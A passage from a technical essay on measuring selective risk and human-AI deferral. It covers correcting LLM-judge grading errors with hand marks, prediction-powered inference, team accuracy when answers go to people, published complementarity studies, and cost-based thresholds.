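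A judge can also refer doubtful cases to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge for factual questions that looks for evidence when it is unsure and flags the answer for human review if it remains unsure. The method limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives. Dropping the flagged answers would leave an easier set of questions, so they need to stay in the test with their human marks. The limit applies to all the verdicts together, so the remaining errors could still be concentrated among the tested model's most confident answers.

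### Correcting selective risk

Hand-marked answers can reveal errors that all the judges share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to correct the measured accuracy. Their formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let p be the share of answers the judge passes. The judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of right answers it passes, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it fails. Then:

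corrected accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The same formula inverts the relation for selective risk in the previous section, where a was the share of wrong answers the judge passes and b the share of right answers it fails:

corrected risk = (measured risk − b) ÷ (1 − a − b)

With a measured risk of 6.7%, a = 10% and b = 5%, this gives a true risk of (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.02, or 2%.

An evaluator has to estimate a and b from a limited number of hand marks, and the interval around the result has to reflect this. Let n be the number of answers the judge marks, and let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of wrong and right answers in the hand-marked sample. With θ for the corrected accuracy, the approximate variance is:

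variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable when samples are small. In simulations with 1,000 judge-marked and 200 hand-marked answers, their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval computed from the raw judge marks almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

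This correction works badly at low risk, which is the goal of selective prediction. The next table shows the approximate half-width of a 95% interval for a judge with a = 10% and b = 5%, given 1,000 judge-marked answers and a random sample of 200 hand-marked ones.

| Method | True risk 40% | True risk 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Hand marks alone | ±6.8 points | ±1.9 points |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | ±5.5 points | ±4.0 points |
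| PPI++ | ±4.3 points | ±1.7 points |

When the true risk is 2%, most of the apparent errors are right answers that the judge marked wrong. A small mistake in estimating b is then as large as the risk itself, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the correction beats hand marks alone only when the risk is between about 6% and 94%, even with unlimited judge marks. If both are below about 85%, it never does. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat hand marks alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

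PPI++, in the last row, is a version of *prediction-powered inference*. It starts from the hand marks and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimated risk = hand-marked risk + λ × (judge's risk on the large set − judge's risk on the hand-marked sample)

If the judge finds a higher error rate in the large set than in the sample, the sample was probably a little too easy, so the method raises the estimate. It chooses λ to minimize the variance. In the table's example, λ is about 0.7 at 40% risk and 0.2 at 2% risk. A useless judge would get a λ near zero, so the estimate would rely almost entirely on the hand marks.

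*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies this idea to AI evaluation, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to ranking metrics. There seem to be no applications to selective risk or AUROC yet. Extending it to selective risk is easy. Once the evaluator has fixed the threshold, selective risk is an average over the accepted answers, so the formula applies directly if both sets of marks come from those answers. AUROC is harder because it depends on pairs of answers.

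### Why the rates must come from accepted answers

Estimates of a and b from the whole test set can be wrong at a given threshold, because the judge's error rates can depend on which answers the system accepts. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The judge passes half of the 60, because many of them repeat common mistakes that the judge also makes. It also fails 5% of the 940 right answers, so the measured risk is (30 + 47)/1,000 = 7.7%. Over the whole test set, however, the judge passes only 10% of wrong answers, because most of them are less plausible.

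| Source of the rates | a | b | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 10% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Accepted answers | 50% | 5% | 6.0% |

Correcting with the whole-set rates changes the measured risk from slightly too high to just over half the true value. An operator who relied on the corrected figure would release a system nearly twice as risky as reported.

Lee and colleagues show that their sensitivity-specificity correction stays unbiased when the hand-marked sample and the test set have different accuracies, provided the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers are the same in both sets. In their simulation, the test accuracy was 50% and the accuracy of the hand-marked sample ranged from 25% to 75%. The simple form of prediction-powered inference became biased, while the correction did not. Raising the confidence threshold changes the accuracy, which the correction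 can handle, but it may also change which kinds of wrong answer remain. If the judge's error rate on wrong answers changes as a result, the correction becomes biased. Sampling the hand-marked answers at random from the accepted ones avoids both problems.

### Choosing which answers to mark by hand

Randomly sampling accepted answers is simple but may waste effort. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that the judge mark everything and people mark a subsample, with more human marks where the judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly.

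In the earlier example of 1,000 accepted answers with a true risk of 2%, the judge failed 67 answers, of which only 18 were wrong, and passed 933, of which 2 were wrong. A fail from this judge is unreliable, whereas a pass is nearly always correct. An evaluator who can mark 200 answers by hand could therefore check all 67 failed answers and a random 133 of the passed ones. They would find 18 errors among the failed answers, or 1.8% of all accepted answers. They would probably find none in the sample of passed answers, in which case the 95% upper limit would be about 2.3% for the error rate among passed answers and about 3.9% for the selective risk. A random sample of 200 from all accepted answers that contained four errors would give a limit of about 4.5% for the selective risk.

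After sampling in this way, the evaluator can't estimate a and b from raw counts, because answers that the judge rejected are heavily overrepresented in the sample. The evaluator has to weight each hand-marked answer by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an answer with a one-in-seven chance counts as seven answers.

To correct the whole risk-coverage curve, the evaluator also needs hand-marked answers at every level of confidence. The evaluator can divide the answers into bands by confidence and mark a random sample from each. The sample should include a larger share of the top bands, because errors there count most. Those bands also contain few wrong answers, so the evaluator must mark many answers to estimate how often the judge marks confident errors as correct.

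Because AURC and AUGRC weight each error by its rank alone, an evaluator can also correct them directly. With human and judge marks equal to 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right":

corrected area = area from judge marks + sum over hand-marked answers of [weight × (human mark − judge mark) ÷ chance of selection]

The judge that passes D and fails H gives the ten answers an AURC of 0.113, while the true value is 0.189. D has a weight of 0.110 and H a weight of 0.034. If each answer has a one-in-two chance of selection, the corrected value depends on whether the sample includes these two answers:

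| Hand-marked answers include | Corrected AURC, even chances | Corrected AURC, D always marked |
|---|---|---|
| neither D nor H | 0.113 | – |
| H only | 0.045 | – |
| D only | 0.332 | 0.222 |
| D and H | 0.265 | 0.155 |
| Average | 0.189 | 0.189 |

Both designs are correct on average, however bad the judge is, but always marking D makes the result much more stable. In practice the evaluator doesn't know where the judge is wrong, but does know which answers have large weights and which ones the judges disagree on, so it helps to mark those answers more often.

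### Why each model needs its own hand marks

When comparing two models, an evaluator could save labour by hand-marking only one model's answers and using the resulting rates for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can give badly wrong results. The study used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. On biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points.

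| Estimate of Gemma's lead on biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge marks | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++ with separate hand marks | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The shared correction made the raw result worse. Its 95% intervals lay entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently reported that the better model was much worse. This happened because both judges assessed Qwen's answers far more reliably than Gemma's. *Youden's J*, defined as 1 − a − b, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any difference between the two models' rates.

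Using separate rates removed the confident mistake, but the intervals were more than 90 points wide. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the lead. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most attractive answer.

Checking that J is similar for both models is sensible but doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. With the shared correction, Gemma still appeared worse by 8.9 and 5.7 points, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler found that PPI++ with separate hand marks behaved best of the methods tested. The study concerns accuracy at full coverage. Comparing selective risks is probably harder, because each model accepts different questions and the accepted answers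 contain fewer errors from which to estimate a.

### Checking the ranking itself

Corrected risks help an operator predict how a system will perform, but a researcher comparing confidence scores mainly needs the judge to rank them correctly. Judges with similar F1 can rank them differently, as the previous section showed, so Ilia and Aziz advise validating a judge on the ranking it produces. The evaluator computes the chosen metric for every confidence score with human marks, repeats this on the same answers with the judge's marks, and compares the two rankings.

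They marked 100 answers by hand for each combination of model and question set, 1,200 in all. To check the effect of sampling, they repeatedly drew 20 of the 100 questions, treated scores as tied if their AUROC differed by no more than 0.025, and got similar results.

A hundred marks are enough to catch a judge that moves the best score to sixth place, but not to separate two good scores. With 60 right answers, 40 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.8, the standard error of AUROC is between 0.04 and 0.05, although it is smaller for the difference between two scores that rate the same answers. The evaluator should repeat the check for a new model, question set, metric or group of confidence scores. Ilia and Aziz call it a gamble to rely on someone else's validation from a different setting.

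Collecting enough marks to settle a close comparison with certainty is impractical. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) examines how many marks are needed to establish which of two selective systems has the better AUGRC, whatever the remaining marks turn out to be. Under its assumptions, about half the marks can be enough in principle, but any procedure that guarantees the right answer has to read nearly all of them, and one that reads fewer can provide only statistical evidence.

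### Spending a fixed labelling budget

Suppose an evaluator has one model, 2,000 free-text answers, several confidence scores and enough money to mark 400 answers by hand. I would suggest the following order:

1. Add a task with exact checks if one resembles the intended use. It costs no hand marks, and a score that does badly on both tasks is easy to rule out.
2. Run four or more judge-and-prompt combinations on all 2,000 answers, including models of different strength. Compute the metric for each combination and for the majority vote.
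3. Mark 100 answers by hand, chosen at random from the whole set. Rank the confidence scores by these marks and drop any judge that gives a clearly different order at the top.
4. Choose the confidence score and the threshold, and don't change them after this point.
5. Spend the other 300 marks on accepted answers. Cover every confidence band, with extra marks for the most confident answers, those the judge failed and those on which the judges disagree. Record each answer's chance of selection.
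6. Estimate a and b among the accepted answers, and correct the risk with weighted hand marks. If the risk is only a few percent or J is low, give the judge little weight or none.
7. Report the raw and corrected risks with their intervals, the values of a and b, and the number of hand marks behind each.

If the evaluation compares two models, each needs its own hand marks, so the 400 marks are split into 200 per model. It is then usually better to use them at one threshold that matters to the operator than to estimate the full curve.

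## Counting the human's own errors

Selective risk tells an operator how often the model's released answers are wrong. Under deferral, users also receive a person's answers, and some of those are wrong too. *Team accuracy* counts both. It is the share of all questions that end with a right answer, whoever gave it:

team accuracy = coverage × model's accuracy on kept questions + (1 − coverage) × person's accuracy on deferred questions

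Research on *learning to defer*, which trains models to hand some cases to an expert, minimises the matching error rate. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version in which a kept question adds 1 to the loss if the model is wrong, and a deferred question adds 1 if the expert is wrong, plus an optional penalty for asking.

An operator will want to know whether the team does better than the person or the model would do alone. Let c be coverage. Let M stand for the model's accuracy and P for the person's, each measured separately on the kept and the deferred questions. Then:

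team = c × M(kept) + (1 − c) × P(deferred)

person alone = c × P(kept) + (1 − c) × P(deferred)

model alone = c × M(kept) + (1 − c) × M(deferred)

Subtracting the second line from the first, and then the third from the first, gives two identities:

team − person alone = c × [M(kept) − P(kept)]

team − model alone = (1 − c) × [P(deferred) − M(deferred)]

The team therefore does better than the person alone only if the model does better than the person on the questions it answers itself. For the team to do better than the model alone, the person must do better than the model on the deferred questions.

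A risk-coverage curve shows neither, because it doesn't measure the person's accuracy. It gives the model's accuracy on the kept questions, and an evaluator can work out the model's accuracy on the deferred ones from the same grades. A deployed system collects the person's answers to deferred questions, which are enough for the second identity once someone has graded them. The first identity also needs the person's answers to the kept questions, which the system would never send them. The evaluator has to collect those answers separately, but a random sample is enough.

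### The ten answers with the person's mistakes included

With the threshold between F and G, the system keeps the model's answers to questions A to F and defers G to J to the person. The model is right on five of the six questions it keeps. The person is right on H and I, two of the four deferred questions.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6/10 | 60% |
| Four questions deferred at random (average) | 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 70% | 64% |
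| Person alone | 7/10 | 70% |
| Actual team | (5 + 2)/10 | 70% |
| Best possible choice of four to defer | (6 + 2)/10 | 80% |
| Team, assuming a person who is right 70% of the time on any question | (5 + 2.8)/10 | 78% |
| Team, assuming a perfect person | (5 + 4)/10 | 90% |

The team beats the model by ten points and random deferral by six, so the confidence score is useful. But the team is no more accurate than the person working alone, because the person is also right on five of the six questions the model keeps. The operator still benefits because the person answers four questions instead of ten.

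The 78% estimate is eight points too high because it uses the person's overall accuracy of 70%. The person is right on only 50% of the four deferred items, since G and J are hard for both the person and the model. Assuming a perfect person overstates the team's accuracy by 20 points.

The best possible choice reaches 80% by deferring D and I, where the person would correct the model, and using the other two deferrals on G and J, which the person and the model both get wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) define two quantities that determine this maximum. The *opportunity* is the share of questions on which the person is right and the model wrong, here 20%. The *risk* is the share on which the model is right and the person wrong, here 10% (only B). A perfect chooser's accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus the opportunity. Its lead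 over the more accurate of the person and the model equals the smaller of opportunity and risk, here 10 points.

Two systems can have the same coverage and selective risk but different team accuracy. Suppose another confidence score defers D, G, H and I and keeps the other six. The model is again right on five of the six kept questions, so selective risk is again 17%. But the person is right on three of the four deferred questions, so the team scores 80% instead of 70%.

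The choice of threshold also depends on the person. The next table uses the original confidence score.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Team, actual person | Team, 70% on any question | Team, perfect person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 76% | 100% |
| 40% | 25% | 70% | 72% | 90% |
| 60% | 17% | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 80% | 25% | 70% | 74% | 80% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

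If the person never errs, as in the last column, deferring every answer is at least as good as any other policy, so an evaluator who assumes this has to limit or penalise deferrals for the threshold to matter. Every wrong final answer in that column is a model error that the system accepted, so team accuracy equals one minus the generalised risk. Averaged over all coverages, team accuracy is one minus AUGRC, or 0.88 for the ten answers. AUGRC can therefore be read as a measure of deferral to a fallback that never errs.

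### Perfect and simulated people

*Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) tested deferral on 500 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The system deferred a problem when the model's written reasoning was unusually long. Qwen3 235B-A22B was wrong on 2.8% of the problems. When the system deferred 7.5% of them, the error rate on the rest fell to about 1%.

Zellinger and Thomson assume that the human expert answers every question instantly and perfectly. They score deferral as if it were abstention, using only the model's accuracy on the questions it answers itself, so that accuracy doesn't rise automatically as the system defers more. This is a fair way to measure the model, but it doesn't show how accurate the whole system would be with a real expert.

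The second identity gives a rough answer. The model's total error rate is 2.8%, and its errors on the kept problems amount to about 0.9% of all problems, so its errors on the deferred problems amount to about 1.9%. Since 7.5% of all problems were deferred, the model was wrong on about a quarter of those. An expert who solved 60% of the deferred problems would raise the system's total error rate to about 3.9%. To lower it, the expert has to solve more than about 75% of them.

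Zellinger and Thomson call this difficulty "accuracy drag". If the same questions are hard for the expert and the model, the expert's error rate will be higher on deferred questions than on questions in general. They recommend choosing experts by their error rate on the questions where the model does badly, and leaving easy questions out of the screening test. They also speculate that able mathematicians may do worse than a model on routine problems, which bore them, and better on problems that need ingenuity. If so, expert and model errors would be less correlated than feared, but Zellinger and Thomson did not test this.

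*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models in detail a queue of deferred questions waiting for a limited number of experts, but it still assumes that the experts "always provide the correct answer". The assumption matters more in this design because the system also learns how reliable the model is at each confidence level by comparing the model's answers with the experts'. An expert's mistake would therefore give the user a wrong answer and also count wrongly against the model, as a judge error does.

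Other studies simulate people who make mistakes. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) does this on one of its test sets, with simulated experts who are right 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. It also uses CIFAR-10H, a set of recorded human labels for CIFAR-10 photographs. Where human labels were missing, for instance for attributes of the photographed objects, it assumes people are always right. One evaluation can therefore combine simulated, recorded and assumed-perfect human answers, and readers have to check which kind each result uses.

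*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who tire. Their accuracy rises as they warm up, then falls as they handle more cases. In one example curve, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. When the simulated person errs, the program picks a wrong label at random. The chance of error depends on workload but not on the case, so a blurred image is no harder for this person than a sharp one.

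Zhang and colleagues report that deferral systems beat both the model alone and the person alone at every coverage strictly between zero and one. The two identities suggest that the simulation makes this result easier to achieve. If the person's accuracy at a given moment is the same on every case, a confidence score only has to separate cases where the model's accuracy is above that figure from cases where it is below. Real people tend to be more accurate on the first group and less accurate on the second, which shrinks both gains.

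### Recorded answers and people who change

An evaluator can use recorded human answers instead of inventing error rates. People answer all the test questions in advance, without seeing the model's output, and the evaluator looks up their answer whenever the system defers. The person's column in the table of ten answers is one such record. The same record works for every threshold and confidence score, and it preserves any tendency of people and the model to get the same questions wrong.

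In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) study experts whose accuracy changes during a session, using both simulated and recorded answers. As evidence that such changes are large, they cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also found nine CIFAR-10H annotators who passed the attention checks but lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions.

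The simulated expert's accuracy follows a real annotator's curve over 50 steps but does not depend on the image. Mou and colleagues tested this simplification by replaying the annotators' actual answers, 200 per person. The table shows how much a deferral rule that tracks the expert over time improved on one that ignores time.

| Annotator | Gain with simulated answers | Gain with recorded answers |
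|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

The gains are similar, although 200 answers were too few to distinguish the last one from zero. This supports using the simulation to compare two deferral rules. It is weaker evidence for the simulated level of team accuracy, since errors shared by model and person could lower accuracy under both rules by a similar amount and leave the gain unchanged. People also find it much easier to recognise a photographed ship or frog than to answer most questions that an operator would want to defer.

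Drift in the human's accuracy matters to an evaluator even when the system does not account for it. An average from a short session, when the person is fresh, overstates their accuracy over a full day of deferred questions, so the record should include the order and time of the answers. The next section covers the burden of the workload itself, along with the other penalties.

### What people score on the questions a model finds hard

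Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people to 1,886 questions, some multiple-choice and some free-text. They collected three to five human answers to each question and used at most three in the analysis. The model, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times. The two sets below contain only free-text factual questions.

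| Question set | One person | Majority vote of people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| All sets except SimpleQA Verified | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The difference between the first two columns matters if a deployed system will ask one person, because an evaluation that uses a majority vote measures a better and more expensive fallback than the system will have.

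Xu and colleagues then looked at the 191 questions on which the model was least confident. People answered 28.4% of them correctly and the model 37.7%. By the second identity, sending all these questions, about an eighth of the total, to people would lower the system's overall accuracy by about one point. A simulation with a constant human error rate would have predicted a gain, because people's overall accuracy of 43.5% or 49.9% is higher than the model's 37.7% on this subset.

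Human accuracy drops on the subset partly because Xu and colleagues took the least confident tenth of every other question set but a fifth of Big-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks on which people did badly. This larger share explains only about four points of the drop. Most of the rest seems to come from questions that are hard for both people and the model.

Excluding SimpleQA Verified, the model was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of questions. Choosing between the model's and people's answers by their calibrated confidence scores raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain to how few questions gave people a chance to correct the model, and to the model's confidence, which was distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers.

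Shi and colleagues ran a larger study of the same kind, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets about factual accuracy, deception, unsafe actions and related matters. They collected answers from 416 people and used the most common of three answers to each question. The model in the next table is Claude Sonnet.

| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| People right | 62.5% |
| Model right | 65.3% |
| People right, model wrong (opportunity) | 12.7% |
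| Model right, people wrong (risk) | 15.5% |
| Perfect chooser | 78.0% |

People were right on about 76% of the questions the model got right, but on only 36.7% of those it got wrong. If human and model errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions the model got wrong, and a perfect chooser between the two would have scored 87%. Shared errors lower that maximum score by nine points. Some of this reduction comes from pooling easy and hard datasets, but an operator whose users ask both easy and hard questions faces the same effect.

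Even the lower ceiling is well above what either member scores alone, so deferral could improve on both. The deferral rules that Shi and colleagues tried mostly failed to do so. They compared 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each, they reported the rule that did best on the test questions, which favours the rules. On average, the result was still 0.3 points below the better member of the pair.

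The people in both studies were paid online participants, not specialists in the subjects they were asked about. A hospital that defers to a cardiologist may do much better. But a high score on a general examination does not show that a specialist will do better on the deferred questions, so that advantage also has to be measured on those questions.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were also positively correlated on other kinds of task, strongly on forecasting questions and more modestly on predictions about social-science studies. Prompting the model to correct for human errors or to reason differently did not reliably remove the correlation.

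Human and model errors do not always overlap. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 research pitches in management. The experts were right on 24 of the 56 pitches that the models judged correctly (43%) and on 13 of the 33 that the models misjudged (39%), which is close to what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. A perfect chooser between the two would have scored 78%, against 63% for the models and 42% for the experts. But because the experts were much less accurate overall, a deferral rule would have to identify the 13 pitches that only they judged correctly quite precisely to be useful.

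### Whether teams beat their better member

Research on human-AI teams covers many kinds of collaboration besides deferral. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates as new experiments appear, teams beat people working alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations over 1,955 comparisons. But in the 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, teams fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the human and the AI working alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by the same group put this shortfall at 0.23.

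A paper that compares a human-AI team only with people alone can make the team look successful when the AI alone would have done better. Deferral studies can mislead in the same way if they report only the first identity, which can be positive while the second is negative.

The results behind these averages vary a lot. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in the 2024 data, teams tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the experiments behind the 2024 figures predate today's leading language models and mostly involved classifiers. The newer analysis includes generative systems, but its average is no better.

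Pooling forecasts has not helped much either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined predictions about new ventures that people and models had made independently, and no combination of a person and a model beat the best model. The paper notes that people and models might do better if they worked together during the task, but recorded answers cannot be used to test this.

A deferral system can also fall short because it only chooses between the model's answer and the expert's. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues give an example with four equally likely labels, where the model knows one of two facts and the expert knows the other. Each fact rules out two labels, so the model and the expert are each right half the time, and no deferral rule that sees only the model's fact can do better than 50%. A system that asked the expert for the missing fact would be right every time. Team accuracy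 as defined here is the right measure for a system that hands over the whole question, but it can underestimate what the person knows.

### When the person sees the model's draft

Many deployed systems show the person the model's answer along with the question. Seeing that answer changes what people say, so answers recorded without it don't represent how people respond when using the system. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* that standard learning-to-defer methods treat the information available to each expert as fixed, although the same advice may correct one expert and add little for another.

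Shi and colleagues measured the change. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers were in random order and didn't include the model's confidence. In another condition, Gemini split the task into parts and suggested answers to most of them.

| Condition | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
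|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. When the model's top candidate was wrong and another candidate on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the assistance caused the change.

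For deferral, the balance between the last two columns matters more than the overall figure, because the deferred questions contain an unusually large share of model errors. If the table's rates held for deferred questions, showing the candidate answers would help only when the model was right on more than about 69% of them. The threshold for the subtasks is about 56%. Qwen3, a highly accurate model, exceeded both thresholds in the mathematics test, where it was right on about three quarters of the deferred problems. A less accurate model may fall below them, in which case showing its answers would do harm.

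In Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on low-confidence questions, where the model itself was right only 37.7% of the time. Most of the improvement came on questions where the model's suggestions were correct. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People who score 28% unaided have fewer correct answers to abandon, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. In both studies, assisted people moved closer to the model, but whether that helped depended on the questions.

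Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

Even when people see no draft from the model, their live answers can differ from recorded ones. Someone who receives only deferred questions sees a run of hard cases and knows that the model was unsure, which may make them more careful or more tired. Live tests capture this but are expensive, because changing the threshold changes which questions the person gets and so requires a new test. It is sensible to compare confidence scores and thresholds on recorded answers, then test the chosen system live with the interface that people will use.

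### Grading the person's answers

Team accuracy combines marks for the model's text with marks for the person's, and even a single judge may grade one more strictly than the other. Models tend to write complete, well-spelled sentences, while people abbreviate, make typing errors and leave out words that seem obvious to them. A judge that penalises length will be harder on the model, and one that expects polished text will be harder on the person. A judge model from the same family as the model being tested may also make the same errors and mark a person's correction wrong.

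Published measurements of this imbalance are hard to find, but its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with the same proportions as the ten answers, and that a judge fails 5% of the model's right answers, fails 15% of the person's right answers, and passes 10% of wrong answers from either.

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60% | 61.0% |
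| Person alone | 70% | 62.5% |
| Team | 70% | 67.5% |

The team seems to beat the person by five points, although the two are equally accurate, and its lead over the model shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. Both distortions occur because the judge undervalues the person's answers, which make up all of the person's row, some of the team's and none of the model's.

Shi and colleagues reduced the problem by using a common answer format for people, models and reference answers in each dataset. They also excluded benchmarks that relied on unvalidated language-model judges. An evaluator who needs free text can ask people and the model for answers of the same length and form, hide each answer's source from human graders, and estimate the judge's error rates separately for human and model answers, as when comparing two models.

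The person's refusals also need a scoring rule. If the model declines, the question goes to the person, but if the person replies "I don't know", nobody else is asked. Team accuracy has to count that question as not answered correctly. An evaluator may want to report these refusals separately from wrong answers, which can do more harm.

### Where the fallback is a verified check

Some fallbacks are so nearly perfect that treating them as perfect is a reasonable simplification. A clerk who looks up a customer's balance in the bank's ledger doesn't rely on judgement, and neither does a technician who repeats a measurement with a calibrated instrument. Their accuracy depends little on how hard the question was for the model.

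The check has to produce an answer, not just a verdict on the model's answer. A test suite can show that a program is faulty, but someone still has to write a correct one, and that person can fail. The check also has to be independent of the model's sources. A fact-checker who searches the web may find the same common mistake the model learned there.

Assuming that the fallback is always right overstates team accuracy by the deferral rate times the fallback's error rate on deferred questions. With 40% of questions deferred and a check that fails 1% of the time, the overstatement is 0.4 points. This rarely matters, but it can when the system's remaining error is also small. In the mathematics test by Zellinger and Thomson, an expert who was wrong on 5% of the deferred problems would add about 0.4 points to an error rate of 0.9%, an increase of two fifths. An evaluator can estimate the fallback's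 error rate by adding questions with known answers to the deferred ones, choosing questions on which the model was also unsure.

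## Putting prices on errors, abstentions and handovers

AURC and AUGRC average over all thresholds, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose one. But an operator runs a system at one threshold, and would never pick most of those in the average. For the ten answers, AURC gives the same weight to stopping after D as to stopping after F, although stopping after F is clearly better. To find the threshold an operator would pick, an evaluator needs to know how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, or with a handover to a person.

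### The price of an abstention

Chow's rule sets the threshold from the prices of an error and an abstention. If a wrong answer costs *e*, an abstention costs *a* and a right answer costs nothing, the system should give an answer that has probability p of being right when:

p > 1 − a/e

Only the ratio of the prices matters, so $500 and $100 lead to the same decisions as $5 and $1.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* turns the same rule into a score. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns zero. The expected score from answering is p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering pays when p is above t. With C right answers and E wrong ones on N questions, the average score, or *utility*, is:

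utility = [(1 − t) × C − t × E] ÷ N

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

The second form shows that a system scores above zero only if the share of correct answers among those it gives is greater than t. A system that always abstains scores zero, so it is a useful minimum standard. The next table gives the utility of the ten answers at three values of t.

| Answers given | t = 0.2 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 |
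|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (A to C) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 4 (A to D) | 0.22 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 6 (A to F) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 8 (A to H) | 0.44 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| 10 (all) | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

Giving eight answers is best when t is below 0.5, six when it is between 0.5 and 0.67, and three when it is above 0.67. The other seven coverages included in AURC are not best at any t between 0 and 1.

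Setting a penalty for errors also makes it possible to choose between the invented systems X and Y, which AURC and AUGRC rank differently. If each system uses its best threshold, X has the higher utility when t is below 0.75 and Y when it is above. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer subtracts three times as much utility as a right one adds. An operator who considers errors worse than that should choose Y, which AURC ranks higher, and one who considers them less serious should choose X.

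### Why the threshold needs calibrated confidence

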